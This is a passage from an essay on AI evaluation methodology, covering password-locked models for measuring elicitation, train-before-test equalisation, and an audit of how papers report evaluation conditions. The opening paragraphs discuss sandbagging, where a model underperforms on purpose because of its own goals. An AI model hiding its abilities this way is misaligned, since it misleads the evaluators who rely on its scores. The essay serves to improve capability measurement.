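To measure elicitation growth, an evaluator could apply each year's methods to the same locked model. Suppose it scores 20% when locked and 80% with the password. Methods that bring it to 50% have recovered half of the hidden ability, and if next year's methods bring it to 65%, they have recovered three quarters. The improvement must come from the methods, because everyone starts from the same weights. (Fine-tuning would normally count as added capability, but here it reveals an ability that researchers know was already present.)

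A hidden-ability test requires training an open-weight model for one extra round and then testing it. Its weakness is that the password lock is artificial. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. Agents also fail for reasons that a password does not imitate, such as a poor browser or a small token budget. Hidden-ability tests therefore seem better for finding weak elicitation methods than for estimating a yearly rate of creep.

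### Equal training before the test

Some models score well partly because their training has made them familiar with a type of task. One remedy, called train-before-test, is to give every model the same task-specific training before scoring it. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, credit this method to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues and say it made rankings more consistent across benchmarks and removed apparent gaps between newer and older models.

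The result can depend heavily on the training data. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small mathematics model on different datasets, its accuracy on the benchmark MATH500 varied by more than 16%. They therefore developed a method that needs only one example with a known answer. They first train the model on that example with reinforcement learning. The model then answers the benchmark questions repeatedly and is rewarded when its answer matches its most common one, so this second stage doesn't use the correct answers.

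Wang and Heckel applied this method to a 7-billion-parameter base model and to several versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. Before the extra training, the fine-tuned versions scored 27 points higher on average than the base model. Afterwards the gap almost disappeared, although a version trained on a stronger model's outputs kept an advantage.

They conclude that much of the reported improvement came from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. But the training used to equalise the models is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics, so it may have taught the base model some of what the other versions had already learned. The experiment shows that the base model could catch up with little help, but not that it had the ability all along.

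The equivalent for agents would be to train every model on practice tasks in the reference scaffold for the same amount of time. This could reduce the advantage of models whose earlier training happened to cover that scaffold. It would cost far more than an ordinary evaluation, and outsiders can't do it for closed models unless the developer allows fine-tuning. It would also measure performance after adaptation, so the untrained score would still be worth reporting.

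### Recording how each score was obtained

These designs need a record of the conditions behind each score, and published papers rarely provide one. In *Frontier Lag*, an audit first posted in May 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor identified 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They could examine the full text of 4,766. The table shows how often those papers reported each detail, counting only papers to which it applied.

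| Detail | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting, apart from the date | 1.18% |

The share of papers reporting every applicable setting rose from 0.60% in 2023 to only 3.00% in 2026. Only 5% of coding papers gave dates, compared with 28% of medical papers.

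The audit also found that the median paper's best model was about 10 points behind the leading model on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the estimated time of testing. Most papers gave no test date, and for these Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap was only 3.5 points among papers that gave a date, so the missing dates make the age of the evidence uncertain.

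A language model extracted these details, and about half of the full-text papers were medical, so the percentages may not hold for AI research in general. They also describe academic papers, not reports from specialist evaluators such as METR.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. Its three core items are the exact model version, the level of AI capability that a paper claims to represent, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting these would take about two sentences. This would be an improvement, but the core items do not identify the scaffold, so they are not enough to separate models from elicitation. An analyst would also need the scaffold's version, its tools, the token limit, the number of attempts and the date.

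Hoyle and colleagues likewise ask fishing crews to record fully in their logbooks how they deploy their gear. AI developers may not want to publish the prompts in a commercial scaffold, but a version number would at least show whether two runs used the same scaffold.

Old scores also need labels showing which version of the test produced them. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, labels the scores of withdrawn models this way and keeps them permanently. Readers can then see which scores they shouldn't compare directly, but putting scores from two versions on one scale still requires models tested on both.
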